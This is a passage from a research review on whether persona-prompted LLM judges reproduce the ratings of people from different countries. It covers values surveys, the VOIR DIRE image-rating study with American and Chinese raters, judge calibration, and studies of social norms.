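| Brazil | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Turkey | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| India | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.72 |

The persona improved the match for every country, by 0.16 on average. But the Chinese persona's answers resembled those of Americans (0.75) much more than those of Chinese people (0.43), even though real Chinese respondents' average answers do not correlate strongly with those of any other country in the set. The Indian persona did worst. Indian respondents' answers were closer to the Arab persona's (0.57) than to the Indian persona's.

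So a persona can move a judge's answers closer to those of the country it names and still leave them closer to another country's. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté conclude that prompts steer the answers to some extent but do not overcome a systematic bias toward the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Japan probably belongs to this group because its people's average answers resemble those of the other three. The models mostly gave fairly neutral answers, with progressive ones on some social questions. In most settings, for instance, they rated homosexuality as highly justifiable, although this is one of the questions on which the real countries differ most. Models from Chinese developers showed much the same pattern as the others.

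### The French persona and the newer models

Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, examined the level of the answers, which correlations don't measure. They asked eight models Hofstede's 24 questions fifty times for each of six countries, then added up the gaps between the models' scores and the published national scores on the six dimensions. Naming the country reduced the total gap for seven of the eight models. DeepSeek-V3.1's gap, summed over the six countries, fell from 1,037 points to 792. Llama 3.1 was the exception, and its scores moved away from the requested country's in five of the six cases.

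Results also varied by country. Summed over the eight models, the gap shrank by 22% for India, 19% for Japan, 17% for China and 13% for the United States, but grew by 4% for Iran and 14% for France. With a French persona, every model was closer to the United States than to France. GPT-5, for example, was 159 points from France and 75 from the United States. Luther and Brown suspect that GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, whose scores varied most from country to country, moved too far in response to the personas.

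None of the eight models came close to China by the researchers' standard, an average gap of less than 15 points per dimension, although two of the models come from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, by the same two researchers, reports better results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. These models reached what the researchers call acceptable matches with both the United States and China when they varied the persona and the prompt language.

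The distances may be unreliable because they depend on a constant that Hofstede's formulas add to each dimension. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté note that nobody has published the constants behind the national scores, so they consider it impossible to compare absolute scores. Luther and Brown instead chose constants that put the midpoint of each dimension at 50. With other constants, a persona that seems to have moved toward France might have moved away, or the reverse. The general pull toward a few rich countries doesn't depend on this choice, since it also appears in the World Values Survey correlations.

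Country prompts still fall short with newer models. Abels and colleagues tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 on ten countries, most of them picked because they lie at the edges of the cultural map. When Gemma 4 was told to answer as the average person from a given country, its answers moved only part of the way to that country's position. Across the models, country prompts worked fairly well for the United Kingdom but much less well for countries such as Ghana, and larger models were not clearly better than smaller ones. Personas built from real respondents' values did better than country names, so at least part of the shortfall comes from information the country prompt leaves out.

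### How far the surveys support the premises

When two prompts differ only in the name of a country, any consistent difference in the answers must come from what the model learned in training. Personas change the answers, and on religion, sexual norms and individualism the changes roughly match the differences between real countries. This is good evidence that models have learned links between cultures and values, and that a persona calls up at least some of them.

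Some of the links are national stereotypes. When Rigouts Terryn and Bulté asked about an ideal job, Gemini's answer as a Dutch person was to organise bicycle tours past cheese factories, windmills and tulip fields. Several of Llama's answers as a Russian began with "Comrade". These replies are no use as descriptions of Dutch or Russian people, even though the country's name clearly had an effect. A change in the answers therefore shows that a persona evokes some associations, but not that those associations are accurate.

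Evidence that the answers fit real members is weaker. For most countries, the persona brings the average answer closer to the real one, but how close depends heavily on the country, and for some the persona moves it further away. The failures are also hard to predict. Poor results for India are less surprising than those for Finland and France, which must be well covered in the training data. A good result for one country is therefore a poor reason to trust the same prompt for another. All these comparisons also use national averages, so they don't test whether simulated Jordanians disagree with one another as real ones do.

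### From answering questions to judging things

Suppose a junior engineer writes to her manager: "Your plan won't work. I've attached a better one." A judge with a Korean persona has to rate the email's rudeness from 1 to 5. Two people can both answer the survey question about respect for authority by saying that respect matters, yet disagree about whether this email lacks it, because one may see bluntness where the other sees a useful warning. To give the right score, the judge has to identify what Korean readers would notice in the email and weigh it as they would, and answering the survey question doesn't require either step.

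Models may also have an advantage on surveys that they lack on other tasks. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that the cultural map has been studied so thoroughly that models may recover its associations more easily than those of less documented domains. For example, a model could have read that Jordan scores high on traditional values, but not what Koreans think of a newly written email.

Tao and colleagues warn against generalising from their results. People's answers to values surveys correlate with how they behave, but people and models may arrive at their answers in very different ways. So a model that gives Jordanian answers to a survey won't necessarily take a Jordanian view of anything else.

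*Evaluating Cultural Adaptability of a Large Language Model via Simulation of Synthetic Personas* (Kwok, Bravansky and Griffin, 2024) was an early step beyond surveys. GPT-3.5 played readers from 15 countries reacting to persuasive news articles, and its responses were compared with those of real participants who had the same demographic traits. Naming the reader's country improved the match, while prompting in the reader's native language made it worse. The improvement is encouraging because the model had to respond to a particular text. But the experiment used only GPT-3.5, which is now old, and participants reported their own reactions to an article, which is not quite the same as grading someone's work or conduct.

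Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Cultural Simulation of Citizen Emotional Responses to Bureaucratic Red Tape*, obtained much less encouraging results. Red tape means rules that take up people's time and effort without serving a purpose. In earlier experiments, between 120 and 150 people in each of Germany, Hong Kong and mainland China had gone through a bureaucratic procedure on camera, and software had inferred their emotions from their faces. Ni and colleagues gave four models the same scenario, first in English with no persona, then in the official language used in the human experiment with a detailed persona. The persona included a profession, a personality, attitudes to policy and scores on Hofstede's dimensions.

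The score measures the overlap between each model's three strongest emotions and people's three strongest. It is the number of emotions on both lists divided by the number of distinct emotions across the two lists. Three shared emotions give 1, two give 0.5 and one gives 0.2. Scores between these values come from averaging repeated runs.

| Model | Germany, no persona | Germany, persona | Mainland China, no persona | Mainland China, persona |
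|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The personas made Gemini match the human participants better for Germany and much worse for mainland China. Otherwise they changed little, although they were far more detailed than a country name. The mainland Chinese participants' strongest emotions were fear, surprise and anger, but none of the models ranked fear in its top three. In Hong Kong, red tape produced no clear emotional pattern, so there was no top three to match. On a separate measure of whether red tape changed people's emotions at all, the persona moved two models closer to the Hong Kong result and two further away.

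Ni and colleagues' results are not enough to conclude that cultural prompting fails outside surveys, because they tested a single scenario, set in a university, and changed the persona and the prompt language together for Germany and mainland China. Their human data are also facial expressions, which they prefer because they avoid the biases of self-report. But an LLM judge has to match the score a person gives, and her face may be a poor guide to that score. A person whose face the software reads as fearful might well say that she was merely annoyed, and she would rate the procedure from 1 to 5 according to what she thought it deserved.

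Neither experiment therefore shows whether a persona that works on surveys also works for judging. It might work less well, because a judge can misread the item as well as misapply the culture's values. Culture might also matter less on some tasks than the surveys suggest, since people who disagree about religion may agree that an email is hard to follow. To find out, researchers need to have the judge score items with and without the persona, and have people from each culture score the same items on the same scale. For the engineer's email, they would ask people in Seoul how rude they find it.

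## A direct test with American and Chinese raters

Lee and colleagues tested this with VOIR DIRE, their set of 626 images, each with a question to answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Six AI models scored every image with an American persona, with a Chinese persona and with no persona. The researchers then compared these scores with those of five American and five mainland Chinese raters.

### The images, the questions and the raters

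The images come in pairs, one with an American subject and one with a mainland Chinese subject, such as a celebratory meal from each culture. Both images in a pair come with the same question. The American and Chinese sets each have 147 images of food or drink, 102 of architecture or symbols and 64 of fashion or people. Gemini 3 Pro Image, Google's image generator, made them all with the same settings. Lee and colleagues preferred generated images because photographs also differ in lighting, composition and general attractiveness, any of which could affect the scores.

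Three bicultural experts, none of whom served as a rater, wrote the questions and discarded unsuitable ones. One discarded question was how appropriate a navy suit was for a law firm, which raters in either country could answer from a dress code. Another was how good a cup of instant noodles looked, which pilot raters from both cultures scored similarly. A third was how proud a man was of his culture, but the picture included a US flag, a bald eagle and a red pickup, so raters would only have counted those objects.

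For each image, the human raters first answered the question. They then placed the image on a five-point scale from Chinese to American, said how subjective the question was, and estimated how likely someone from the other culture would be to understand their score.

Both pools could tell the American images from the Chinese ones. On a scale from −2 (fully Chinese) to +2 (fully American), the American images averaged +1.61 among American raters and +1.70 among Chinese raters, while the Chinese images averaged −1.51 and −1.68 respectively. Both pools also considered nearly nine in ten of the questions subjective. Yet their scores differed by 1.77 points on average, and by 2.89 points on Chinese food. The correlation of −0.12 between the pools therefore reflects different tastes rather than a failure to recognise which culture an image showed.

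Each pool preferred its own culture's images. The Americans scored American images 2.20 points higher than Chinese ones, while the Chinese raters scored Chinese images 0.85 points higher than American ones. The two pools' scores differed by an average of 1.38 points on American images and 2.16 on Chinese ones. These figures imply that, on average, the Americans scored the American images at least 0.9 points higher than the Chinese raters did, and the Chinese images at least 1.7 points lower.

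Three of the six judges come from US developers (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Scout) and three from Chinese developers (GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-VL-Flash). Each judge scored every image under ten prompts, for a total of 37,560 ratings. Two prompts had no persona, one in English and one in simplified Chinese. The other eight covered every combination of persona (American or Chinese), version (basic or advanced) and language.

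### Two measures of lean

Lee and colleagues measure which pool a judge resembles in two ways. The first, Δ, is the judge's mean absolute error against the US pool minus its error against the Chinese pool:

Δ = MAE(US) − MAE(China)

A positive Δ means that the judge's scores are closer to those of the Chinese raters. Δ is different from the conditioning gain, Δs.

The second measure, T, gives the judge's position between the pools. It is −1 if the judge's score equals the Chinese pool's and +1 if it equals the US pool's. The simplest formula with these properties is

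T = (2m − u − c) / (u − c)

where m is the judge's score, u the US pool's and c the Chinese pool's. A judge halfway between the pools has a T of 0. If the pools agree, T is undefined, since there is nothing to lean toward.

Suppose the Americans give the convenience-store meal a 2, the Chinese raters give it a 4, and a judge gives it 3.5. Then Δ is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 and T is −0.5, so the judge appears to lean Chinese. If an American casserole gets a 4 from the Americans, a 2 from the Chinese raters, and 3.5 from the same judge, Δ is −1 and T is +0.5, so the judge appears to lean American. But the judge gave both dishes the same fairly generous score and may have no cultural lean. Neither measure separates generosity from a cultural lean on a single image, and averaging over images helps only if each pool is the more generous one about equally often and by a similar amount.

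### The missing low scores

Over all images and prompts, the judges' mean error was 1.37 against the US pool and 1.03 against the Chinese pool, so Δ was about +0.34. The judges were a little closer to the American raters on American images (0.87, against 1.10 for the Chinese pool) but much closer to the Chinese raters on Chinese images (0.94, against 1.83 for the US pool). The lean toward the Chinese raters was largest for Chinese food (Δ = +1.29) and small for Chinese architecture (+0.21). The two pools also disagreed most about food.

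Lee and colleagues attribute much of this to a calibration failure, meaning that the judges use the scale differently from people. Only 6% to 16% of each model's ratings were a 1 or a 2. The US pool's consensus was 2 or lower on 213 images, about a third of the set, but only 10% to 24% of the judges' ratings on those images were that low. If the Americans give a dish a 1 and the Chinese raters give it a 4, a judge that goes no lower than 3 will be closer to the Chinese score regardless of its cultural preferences.

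Selecting images by their low American scores exaggerates the shortfall somewhat, because a few of those scores will be low partly by chance. A fresh set of American raters would probably score the same images a bit higher. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, a study of essay marking, Sunkavalli (2026) dealt with this by sorting essays by one human rater's marks and comparing the judges with a second rater. With VOIR DIRE, one could sort the images by two Americans' scores and compare the judges with the other three. But the five Americans agreed so closely that chance is unlikely to explain most of the shortfall.

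Other studies confirm that judges often use scales differently from people, but not always in the same direction. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), four of five judges marked answers about Arabic culture more leniently than human experts did, but eleven of Sunkavalli's twelve judges were harsher than the human scores on Brazilian school essays. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026), models scored patients' drawings of a clock from 0 to 5, and their scores clustered away from both ends of the scale, not just the low end. GPT-5 gave a 0 to only 35% of the drawings that deserved one, and a 5 to only 22% of those that deserved a 5. That task isn't cultural, so culture isn't needed to explain why judges avoid part of a scale.

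The wording of the VOIR DIRE prompts may have contributed. The rating instruction asks for an integer from 1 to 5 without saying what a 1 or a 5 means, so a model might well give a 3 to a meal that an American would call bad and score 1. Describing the scores may not be enough, though, since Zhang and colleagues described all six of theirs. A prompt could also tell the judge how often to use each part of the scale. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025) tried this after GPT-4o rated pairs of rocks as less similar than people did. A second prompt reserved the lowest two scores for rocks that differed in every meaningful way and asked for mostly middling ratings. None of the VOIR DIRE prompts gives this kind of guidance, such as that Americans would give many of these images a 1 or a 2.

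### What the personas changed

When the persona matched the culture in the image, the judges' average error against that culture's raters was 0.81, compared with 1.09 for a persona from the other culture. The persona label therefore moved the scores in the right direction. But this compares one persona with another, so it does not show that a matching persona is better than no persona.

To help answer that question, the table shows the lowest error each judge reached under any of the ten prompts, with the persona that produced it in parentheses. The last row gives the distance between the two human pools.

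| Judge | American images, US raters | American images, Chinese raters | Chinese images, US raters | Chinese images, Chinese raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 (none) | 0.97 (Chinese) | 1.26 (American) | 0.78 (none) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.65 (American) | 0.96 (Chinese) | 1.71 (American) | 0.71 (Chinese) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.96 (American) | 1.04 (Chinese) | 1.35 (American) | 0.94 (Chinese) |
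| GLM-5 | 0.59 (none) | 0.96 (Chinese) | 1.69 (American) | 0.68 (none) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.78 (none) | 0.99 (Chinese) | 1.37 (American) | 0.79 (Chinese) |
| Qwen3-VL-Flash | 0.66 (American) | 1.06 (Chinese) | 1.54 (American) | 0.68 (Chinese) |
| Distance between pools | 1.38 | 1.38 | 2.16 | 2.16 |

When the target raters came from the culture shown in the image, five of the twelve best results came from a prompt without a persona. These include GLM-5's 0.59 and 0.68, the lowest errors in their columns. When the target raters came from the other culture, all twelve best results came from a persona matching the raters' culture. So a persona seems to be most useful for reproducing an outsider's ratings, such as an American's ratings of a Chinese breakfast. To reproduce a Chinese rater's ratings of the same breakfast, the model may need only the picture. These results are the best of ten attempts,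 picked after the fact, so a researcher choosing a prompt in advance would probably see somewhat larger errors.

The outsider's view was also the hardest to reproduce. The lowest error against the US raters on Chinese images was 1.26, about twice the lowest same-culture errors. Even with the strongest American persona, the judges scored the Chinese food that Americans liked least more than a point too high. On the 213 images that the US pool had scored at 2 or below, that persona raised the share of equally low judge ratings to only 22% to 27%.

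Allowing for how much the two pools of raters disagreed, the judges did no worse at taking the American view of Chinese images than at taking the Chinese view of American ones. Lee and colleagues see an asymmetry because the best fit to Chinese raters on American images was 0.96, closer than the 1.26 for American raters on Chinese images. But the pools were also closer together on American images, which made the task easier. As a share of the distance between the pools, the best fit was 70% on American images and 58% on Chinese images. Averaged over the six judges, the shares were 72% and 69%.

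The American persona looks less effective when measured by T. On Chinese images, T averaged −0.35 over all ten prompts and −0.20 with American personas. Only Llama 4 Scout crossed the midpoint, reaching +0.13, while the other five judges stayed on the Chinese side under every persona. No persona moved a judge in the wrong direction, but five of the six judges moved further toward the Chinese raters with a Chinese persona than toward the American raters with an American one.

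The rest of the prompt had little effect. Switching between English and Chinese changed the correlations by less than 0.06, and replacing the basic persona with the more detailed advanced one changed Δ by only about 0.02. The second result is surprising because the advanced persona fits the human raters much more closely. Perhaps the judges responded almost entirely to the name of the culture.

A persona might also change the information a model draws on without changing how it responds to a picture. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (Chen, 2026) tested this with personas of people with low vision, colour blindness or hearing loss. Telling the models that their vision was blurred did not change how well any of the 14 recognised objects, whereas blurring the photograph itself made recognition worse, as it does for people. Yet when asked, the models could estimate how blur affects people. These results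 may not apply to taste, and the VOIR DIRE personas did move scores. Still, they are a reason to try asking the judge to forecast the score Americans would give the meal, instead of telling it to be an American.

### Five rated examples

Scored examples might help if the LLM judges misplace the low end of the scale. Lee and colleagues started the prompt with five human-scored images from a separate set, one for each score from 1 to 5. They made four versions, one for each combination of American or Chinese raters and American or Chinese images. Running all ten earlier prompts with each version added 150,240 ratings.

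The examples didn't restore the low scores. On Chinese images, 12.7% of ratings had been a 1 or a 2, and with examples the share was 10.9% to 12.7%. The share of 5s rose by four to seven percentage points. T moved from −0.35 to between −0.40 and −0.44, further toward the Chinese raters. With American personas the change was larger, from −0.20 to between −0.30 and −0.37, and Llama 4 Scout no longer crossed the midpoint.

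The choice of raters whose scores appeared in the examples made little difference. Replacing American raters' scores with Chinese raters' scores changed T by at most 0.04, and changing the culture in the example images changed it by at most 0.05. If the judges had learned a group's taste from the examples, American scores should have brought their ratings closer to the Americans'.

A general rise in scores would explain the result as well as Lee and colleagues' conclusion that the examples deepened the cultural lean. On Chinese images, the judges' average score rose from 3.84 without examples to between 3.90 and 3.98 with them. When a judge's score lies between a low American score and a high Chinese one, raising it by 0.09 increases its error against the Americans by 0.09 and reduces its error against the Chinese raters by the same amount. The changes were almost exactly this size when the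 examples were American images with American scores. The error against the Americans grew by 0.091, and the error against the Chinese raters shrank by 0.094.

The clock drawings show the same pattern, though they involve no cultural difference. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5 thirty scored examples, five for each score. Its accuracy rose from 22% to 52% on drawings that deserved a 5, but only from 35% to 41% on those that deserved a 0. Examples seem to increase models' use of top scores more than bottom ones, at least on these two tasks.

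The VOIR DIRE result applies to examples picked by score rather than by resemblance to the image being judged, so a judge might see two buildings and a jacket before scoring a bowl of noodles. *Interpretive Anchoring for Culturally Situated LLM Evaluation* warns that mismatched reference examples can distort a judge's decisions, and reports better calibration when a program selects examples close to the case being judged. The judges might have learned more about what Americans dislike from American scores for five other bowls of noodles.

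### Is there a cultural lean apart from the missing low scores?

An orientation failure means that a judge leans toward one culture's ratings even when prompted to take another culture's view. Lee and colleagues argue that the judges have this failure in addition to poor calibration. They reason that American personas bring back some of the low scores, but the judges still lean toward the Chinese raters on Chinese images, so the avoidance of low scores cannot explain the remaining lean.

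This would follow if the personas had brought back all the low scores. But at best about a quarter of ratings were low on images where the American consensus was low, and the rest of the shortfall could be producing the remaining lean. For example, a judge with entirely American taste might never return less than 3. If Americans score a Chinese dish 1.5 and Chinese raters score it 4, the judge returns 3. That is 1.5 points from the Americans and 1 point from the Chinese raters, so its T is −0.2, which is also the average T of the real judges with American personas. The dish's scores are invented, but they show that a judge with American taste can have a negative T.

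The same problem affects another of the study's results. Across images, Lee and colleagues find a correlation of −0.72 between Δ and the American score minus the Chinese score (u − c). They rightly take this as evidence that the judges' lean is systematic rather than noise. But a judge that gave every image a 4 would produce a similar pattern. Wherever both pools score 4 or less, its Δ is (4 − u) − (4 − c) = c − u, which is the human difference with the sign reversed.

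They also rule out the explanation that the judges fall back on tastes shared around the world. The lean toward the Chinese raters was slightly stronger where outsiders find Chinese tastes hardest to understand (T = −0.44) than where they find them easiest (T = −0.38). If the judges were relying on shared tastes, the lean should have been weakest in the hardest cases. This is a reasonable argument, but it doesn't show whether the judges are simply generous.

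Correlations are better evidence of a lean toward the Chinese raters that is separate from general generosity, since neither generosity nor an even compression of the scale affects them. All six judges correlated better with the Chinese raters than with the Americans, averaged over the prompts. A hard floor at 3 would affect correlations, because it turns different low scores into the same score. It would weaken the correlation with the Americans more, since many of their scores are low. But a judge with purely American taste and a floor would still put the images in roughly the American order, so a floor alone probably can't explain the result either.

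The judges could, however, correlate better with the Chinese raters without sharing their taste. American raters scored American images 2.20 points higher than Chinese ones, and this difference accounts for much of the variation in their scores. The judges scored American images only 0.16 points higher, so they missed a large part of what determines the American scores. They missed less of what determines the Chinese scores, because the Chinese raters' preference for their own culture's images was weaker. If the judges can tell a well-made dish from a badly made one, which both pools care about, but are nearly indifferent to whether it is American or Chinese, they could correlate better with the Chinese pool.

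Correlations within the Chinese images alone would remove this ambiguity. If judges with an American persona still ranked Chinese dishes more like the Chinese raters than like the American raters, they would be following Chinese taste. Neither high average scores nor ignoring the dish's culture could explain that result.

The effect of a model's country of origin is also ambiguous. After allowing for the image and the prompt, judges from US developers had a Δ about 0.10 lower than those from Chinese developers, so they leaned slightly less toward the Chinese raters. But the two groups' correlations with the rater pools did not differ detectably, so the lower Δ may only mean that US models give somewhat lower scores. All six judges leaned toward the Chinese raters on Chinese images, so choosing an American model does not make the scores match those of American raters.

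A more direct test would correct each judge's scores first and then look for a lean. Sunkavalli shows how such a correction works for essays scored from 0 to 1,000, where the judges' typical error was 191 points. Subtracting each judge's average offset, estimated from 100 essays with human scores, reduced the error to 160, and also adjusting the spread of the scores reduced it to 154. The remaining error included real disagreement about which essays were better, which a general correction cannot remove. With VOIR DIRE, one could use some of the images to fit a correction from each judge's American-persona scores to the US pool's scores, then apply it to the rest. A lean that remained would be much stronger evidence of an orientation failure.

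Even this test has a weakness. If a judge gives a 3 both to a dish that Americans score 1 and to one that they score 3, no correction to its scores can tell the two dishes apart. The probabilities that the model assigned to each possible score might distinguish them. For example, the judge may have given a score of 2 a probability of 0.4 for the first dish and 0.05 for the second, a difference that doesn't appear in the final scores.

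For now, the calibration failure is well established, as is the failure of American personas to reproduce American scores on Chinese images. A separate preference for Chinese taste is possible but unproven. The two problems would need different fixes. A correction fitted to a few dozen human scores might fix a judge that scores too generously, but a judge that ranks dishes by the wrong culture's taste needs different information or training.

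### What depends on these images and raters

The experts looked for questions on which the cultures might disagree and discarded some on which they didn't, so the size of the disagreement doesn't show how often Americans and Chinese people differ over ordinary meals or clothes. Which group the judges lean toward overall also depends on the choice of images, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. A judge that rates generously will agree more with whichever pool of raters is more generous, and the largest differences in this set were over Chinese images that the Chinese raters liked and the Americans didn't. A set with more American dishes that only Americans like could reverse the overall result.

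A check with real photographs suggests how easily this can happen. Lee and colleagues collected 30 pairs of photographs of subjects already in the set and had both pools of raters and all six judges score them. The pools disagreed about as much as they had on the generated versions. The correlation between them was 0.06 in both cases, and the average distance was 1.53 points for the photographs and 1.72 for the generated versions. The judges' lean toward the Chinese raters on Chinese images shrank from 0.44 to 0.18. On the American photographs, they leaned toward the Americans by 0.39. Averaged over the two, the judges leaned slightly toward the Americans, by about 0.1.

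This check makes it unlikely that the human disagreement comes from the image generator. It also supports the finding that judges side with the culture in the picture. It does not support a general lean toward China, though 60 photographs are too few to establish the opposite.

A judge that sides with the culture in the picture might be generous, or the picture might prompt it to apply that culture's standards, much as a persona would. The two explanations are hard to separate here because each pool of raters tended to favour its own culture's images. Exceptions would be more informative, such as a Chinese dish that the American raters liked but the Chinese raters thought was badly made. A generous judge would agree with the Americans about that dish, while one applying Chinese standards would agree with the Chinese raters.

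The choice of raters also limits the result. Lee and colleagues think that recruiting people familiar with both cultures probably reduced the disagreement, since an American who knows China well may rate a convenience-store dinner higher than other Americans would. The American standard might also reflect only the taste of one small circle of university-connected people aged 24 to 30.

### Reporting each pool separately

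Lee and colleagues advise reporting each pool separately, which is useful even if their judges turn out to have no separate cultural lean. Someone who wants American scores for Chinese food needs to know that the judge's scores will be more than a point too high, whether the cause is leniency or a cultural lean. They also recommend treating the difference between the pools' figures as a property of the judge, and stating where a model was developed.

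Reporting a separate error for each pool is not enough to identify the cause, however, and neither is reporting separate correlations. Sunkavalli's twelve judges all correlated with human essay scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores for the same essays differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000. An average error doesn't show whether a judge scores too high or too low. In the Arabic study, Grok 4.3 was only about 2 percentage points too lenient on average, the smallest bias among the lenient judges, but its typical miss was 13 points, the largest of the five, because it missed in both directions. For each pool, researchers should report the judge's average offset and correlation as well as its error, separately for each culture's images.

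## Judging social norms and behaviour across countries

The VOIR DIRE images mostly test taste, so the results may not carry over to judging how people behave. A judge of behaviour also has to notice which acts matter, such as the engineer sending a blunt email or a visitor keeping his hat on indoors.

### A judge with no stated culture

*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), an early test of social behaviour in language models, used GPT-4 as a judge. Pairs of models or people played characters with private goals, such as selling a car for at least a certain price, and GPT-4 rated each character on seven scales. The scale for social rules runs from −10 to 0 because the researchers treat following the rules as a baseline that earns no credit. They define social rules to include unwritten norms, such as not speaking loudly in a library, but they gave GPT-4 and the human raters a narrower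 instruction, to judge whether the character "violates any moral rules or laws". The instruction doesn't mention any culture.

To check the judge, Zhou and colleagues had crowdworkers rate about 200 of the conversations. GPT-4's scores for whether a character had achieved its goal correlated with the workers' average at 0.71 when a model played the character and 0.78 when a person did. The correlations for social rules were only 0.33 and 0.42, and GPT-4 often gave a more lenient score than any of the workers. Lack of variation in the scores may partly explain the low correlations. GPT-4 gave the four models it rated average scores between −0.07 and −0.11 for social rules. Since it could give only whole numbers, roughly 90% or more of the characters must have received a 0, so the correlation depended on a handful of violations.

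The workers were also selected for agreement with the research team. Zhou and colleagues accepted 43 of 235 applicants and rejected those whose ratings of a sample conversation correlated poorly with the team's own, which they call the ground truth. For ratings of goals, this mainly removes careless raters, since anyone who reads closely can tell whether the seller got his price. It may also remove careful readers from the ratings of social rules if they have different ideas about what is wrong. So the check measures how well GPT-4 agrees with people who rate much like one team at an American university, whatever countries those people come from.

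The scenarios may have narrowed the range of norms further. GPT-4 wrote many of them from examples in existing datasets, including Social Chemistry and NormBank, two collections of everyday norms. In *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025) describe such collections as mostly Western.

Later tests have kept the basic design but used newer judges. In Bloom, an open-source tool from Anthropic, one model talks with the model under test and a judge scores the transcript. Ayad and colleagues, who built CuBEs on top of it, point out that Bloom does not account for the user's culture either.

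### Rules of thumb from films

Liu and colleagues examined which norms a model finds in a story, instead of asking it about its values directly. They took 80 film plots from English Wikipedia, 20 each from China, India, Iran and the United States. Three people from the film's country read each plot and wrote three to five rules of thumb that it brought to mind, for example that it is immoral to have an affair while married. GPT-4o wrote five rules for each plot from a prompt that mentioned no culture, and five more from a prompt that began "As someone with a [country] cultural background".

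A second group of 56 people from the four countries then rated the rules, usually five people to a rule. They scored each rule from 1 to 5 on how accurately it described a norm of their culture and how specific it was to that culture. They also said whether it reinforced a stereotype.

The model's rules had an average accuracy of at least 3.8 in every country. Indian and Iranian raters found them as accurate as the human-written rules, American raters scored them 0.1 points higher, and Chinese raters scored them 0.2 points lower. Overall, the model's rules were less specific to the culture than the human-written ones, so they may have been rated accurate partly because people almost anywhere would accept them. Adding the cultural background to the prompt did not significantly change their accuracy or specificity.

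Liu and colleagues suggest that the plots already revealed the culture through names, places and customs, which left the prompt little to add. The results for the VOIR DIRE images fit this explanation, since a persona helped least when the raters came from the culture in the picture. A lack of room for improvement could also explain the result for accuracy, but not the one for specificity, where averages ranged from only 1.7 to 2.8 and a persona that drew out local knowledge could have raised them.

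The rest of the prompt may have weakened the persona's effect. It included an instruction to explain the basics of right and wrong to a computer as if it were a five-year-old child. This is likely to elicit general rules such as "It is rude to curse at people", which was one of the prompt's examples. The human writers, by contrast, had to write rules in line with the established norms of their country. Some of the gap in specificity could therefore come from the instructions rather than from the model's knowledge.

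### Rating rules on a country's behalf

Liu and colleagues also had the model judge existing rules. They sampled 20 from each country and asked it to rate each rule's accuracy from 1 to 5. One prompt mentioned no culture. In the others, according to the appendix, they told the model to estimate how people with, for example, a Chinese background would rate the rule as a description of norms in China. The model was therefore predicting a group's ratings, although the main text describes it as rating "as someone" from the country.

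The researchers ran each prompt 30 times per rule, with some randomness, to get a distribution of scores. They then used Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much each country's distribution differed from the one without a culture. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they overlap less. It averaged 0.12 for the United States, 0.20 for Iran, 0.24 for India and 0.33 for China. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model is most aligned with the United States and least with China.

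The comparison does not support that conclusion because it includes no human ratings to show whether the model's forecasts match what people in each country think. The model could have forecast Chinese opinion badly. In that case, part of the 0.33 would come from forecast error, and Chinese people's actual views might be closer to the model's usual answers than the forecast was. Naming a country also changed the question from whether a rule describes social norms to whether it describes norms in that country. An American who thinks it fine to live alone could still correctly say that a rule against it describes Iran. The experiment does show that naming China changed the ratings most and naming the United States changed them least, but measuring a conditioning gain would require human ratings.

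In the last part of the study, which is about stereotypes, human raters considered the human-written rules significantly more stereotypical than the model's. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may be less careful when they write about their own group, that the model may have too little knowledge of the culture to reproduce its stereotypes, or that its training may have taught it to avoid them. Specific rules also tended to be more stereotypical (the correlation was 0.46), so a model that writes generic rules would tend to produce fewer stereotypes even without training to avoid them.

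To test whether the stereotypes remained, the researchers assembled 338 rules, nearly all from the quarter that each country's raters had found most stereotypical. They added a few by hand that contradict a stereotype, such as "It is bad to work all of the time" for China. The model again predicted how people from each country would rate the rules, and the paper shows the predictions for four of them.

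The model's most likely prediction was that Chinese people would disagree with the rule about overwork, but the Chinese raters moderately agreed. It predicted that most Iranians would strongly agree that living alone as a young bachelor is not encouraged, but the Iranian raters were divided. When asked whether it is unethical to lie for one's own benefit, its most likely prediction for Chinese people was a neutral 3, while it predicted firmer disapproval from people in other countries. Liu and colleagues interpret this as reflecting the stereotype that Chinese people are dishonest. The model predicted that Indians would strongly agree with the remaining rule, which praised marrying within one's own religion, and the Indian raters did agree.

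That last case shows why a judge can be right to predict agreement with a stereotyped rule. In the appendix, all five Chinese raters gave "It is important to study hard in school" a 5 for accuracy, and all five also called it a stereotype. All five Indian raters did the same for a rule that describes arranged marriage as traditional. A judge that predicted a 5 for either rule would be right. A judge errs when it predicts more agreement than there is, or less variety, as with the Iranian bachelors. Liu and colleagues don't report how often this happened across the 338 rules, and the rate can't be estimated from four chosen examples.

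The raters also differ from the people the prompts describe. Each had lived in the relevant country for at least five of the previous fifteen years, but all now lived in the United States or Canada. Before the task, they answered questions about five pictures connected with their culture, which was meant to bring that cultural identity to mind. People who have left China may still take a harsher view of overwork than people who work there. If so, the model's prediction for China could be closer to opinion in Shenzhen than a comparison with these raters suggests.

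### Labelling AI behaviour in twelve countries

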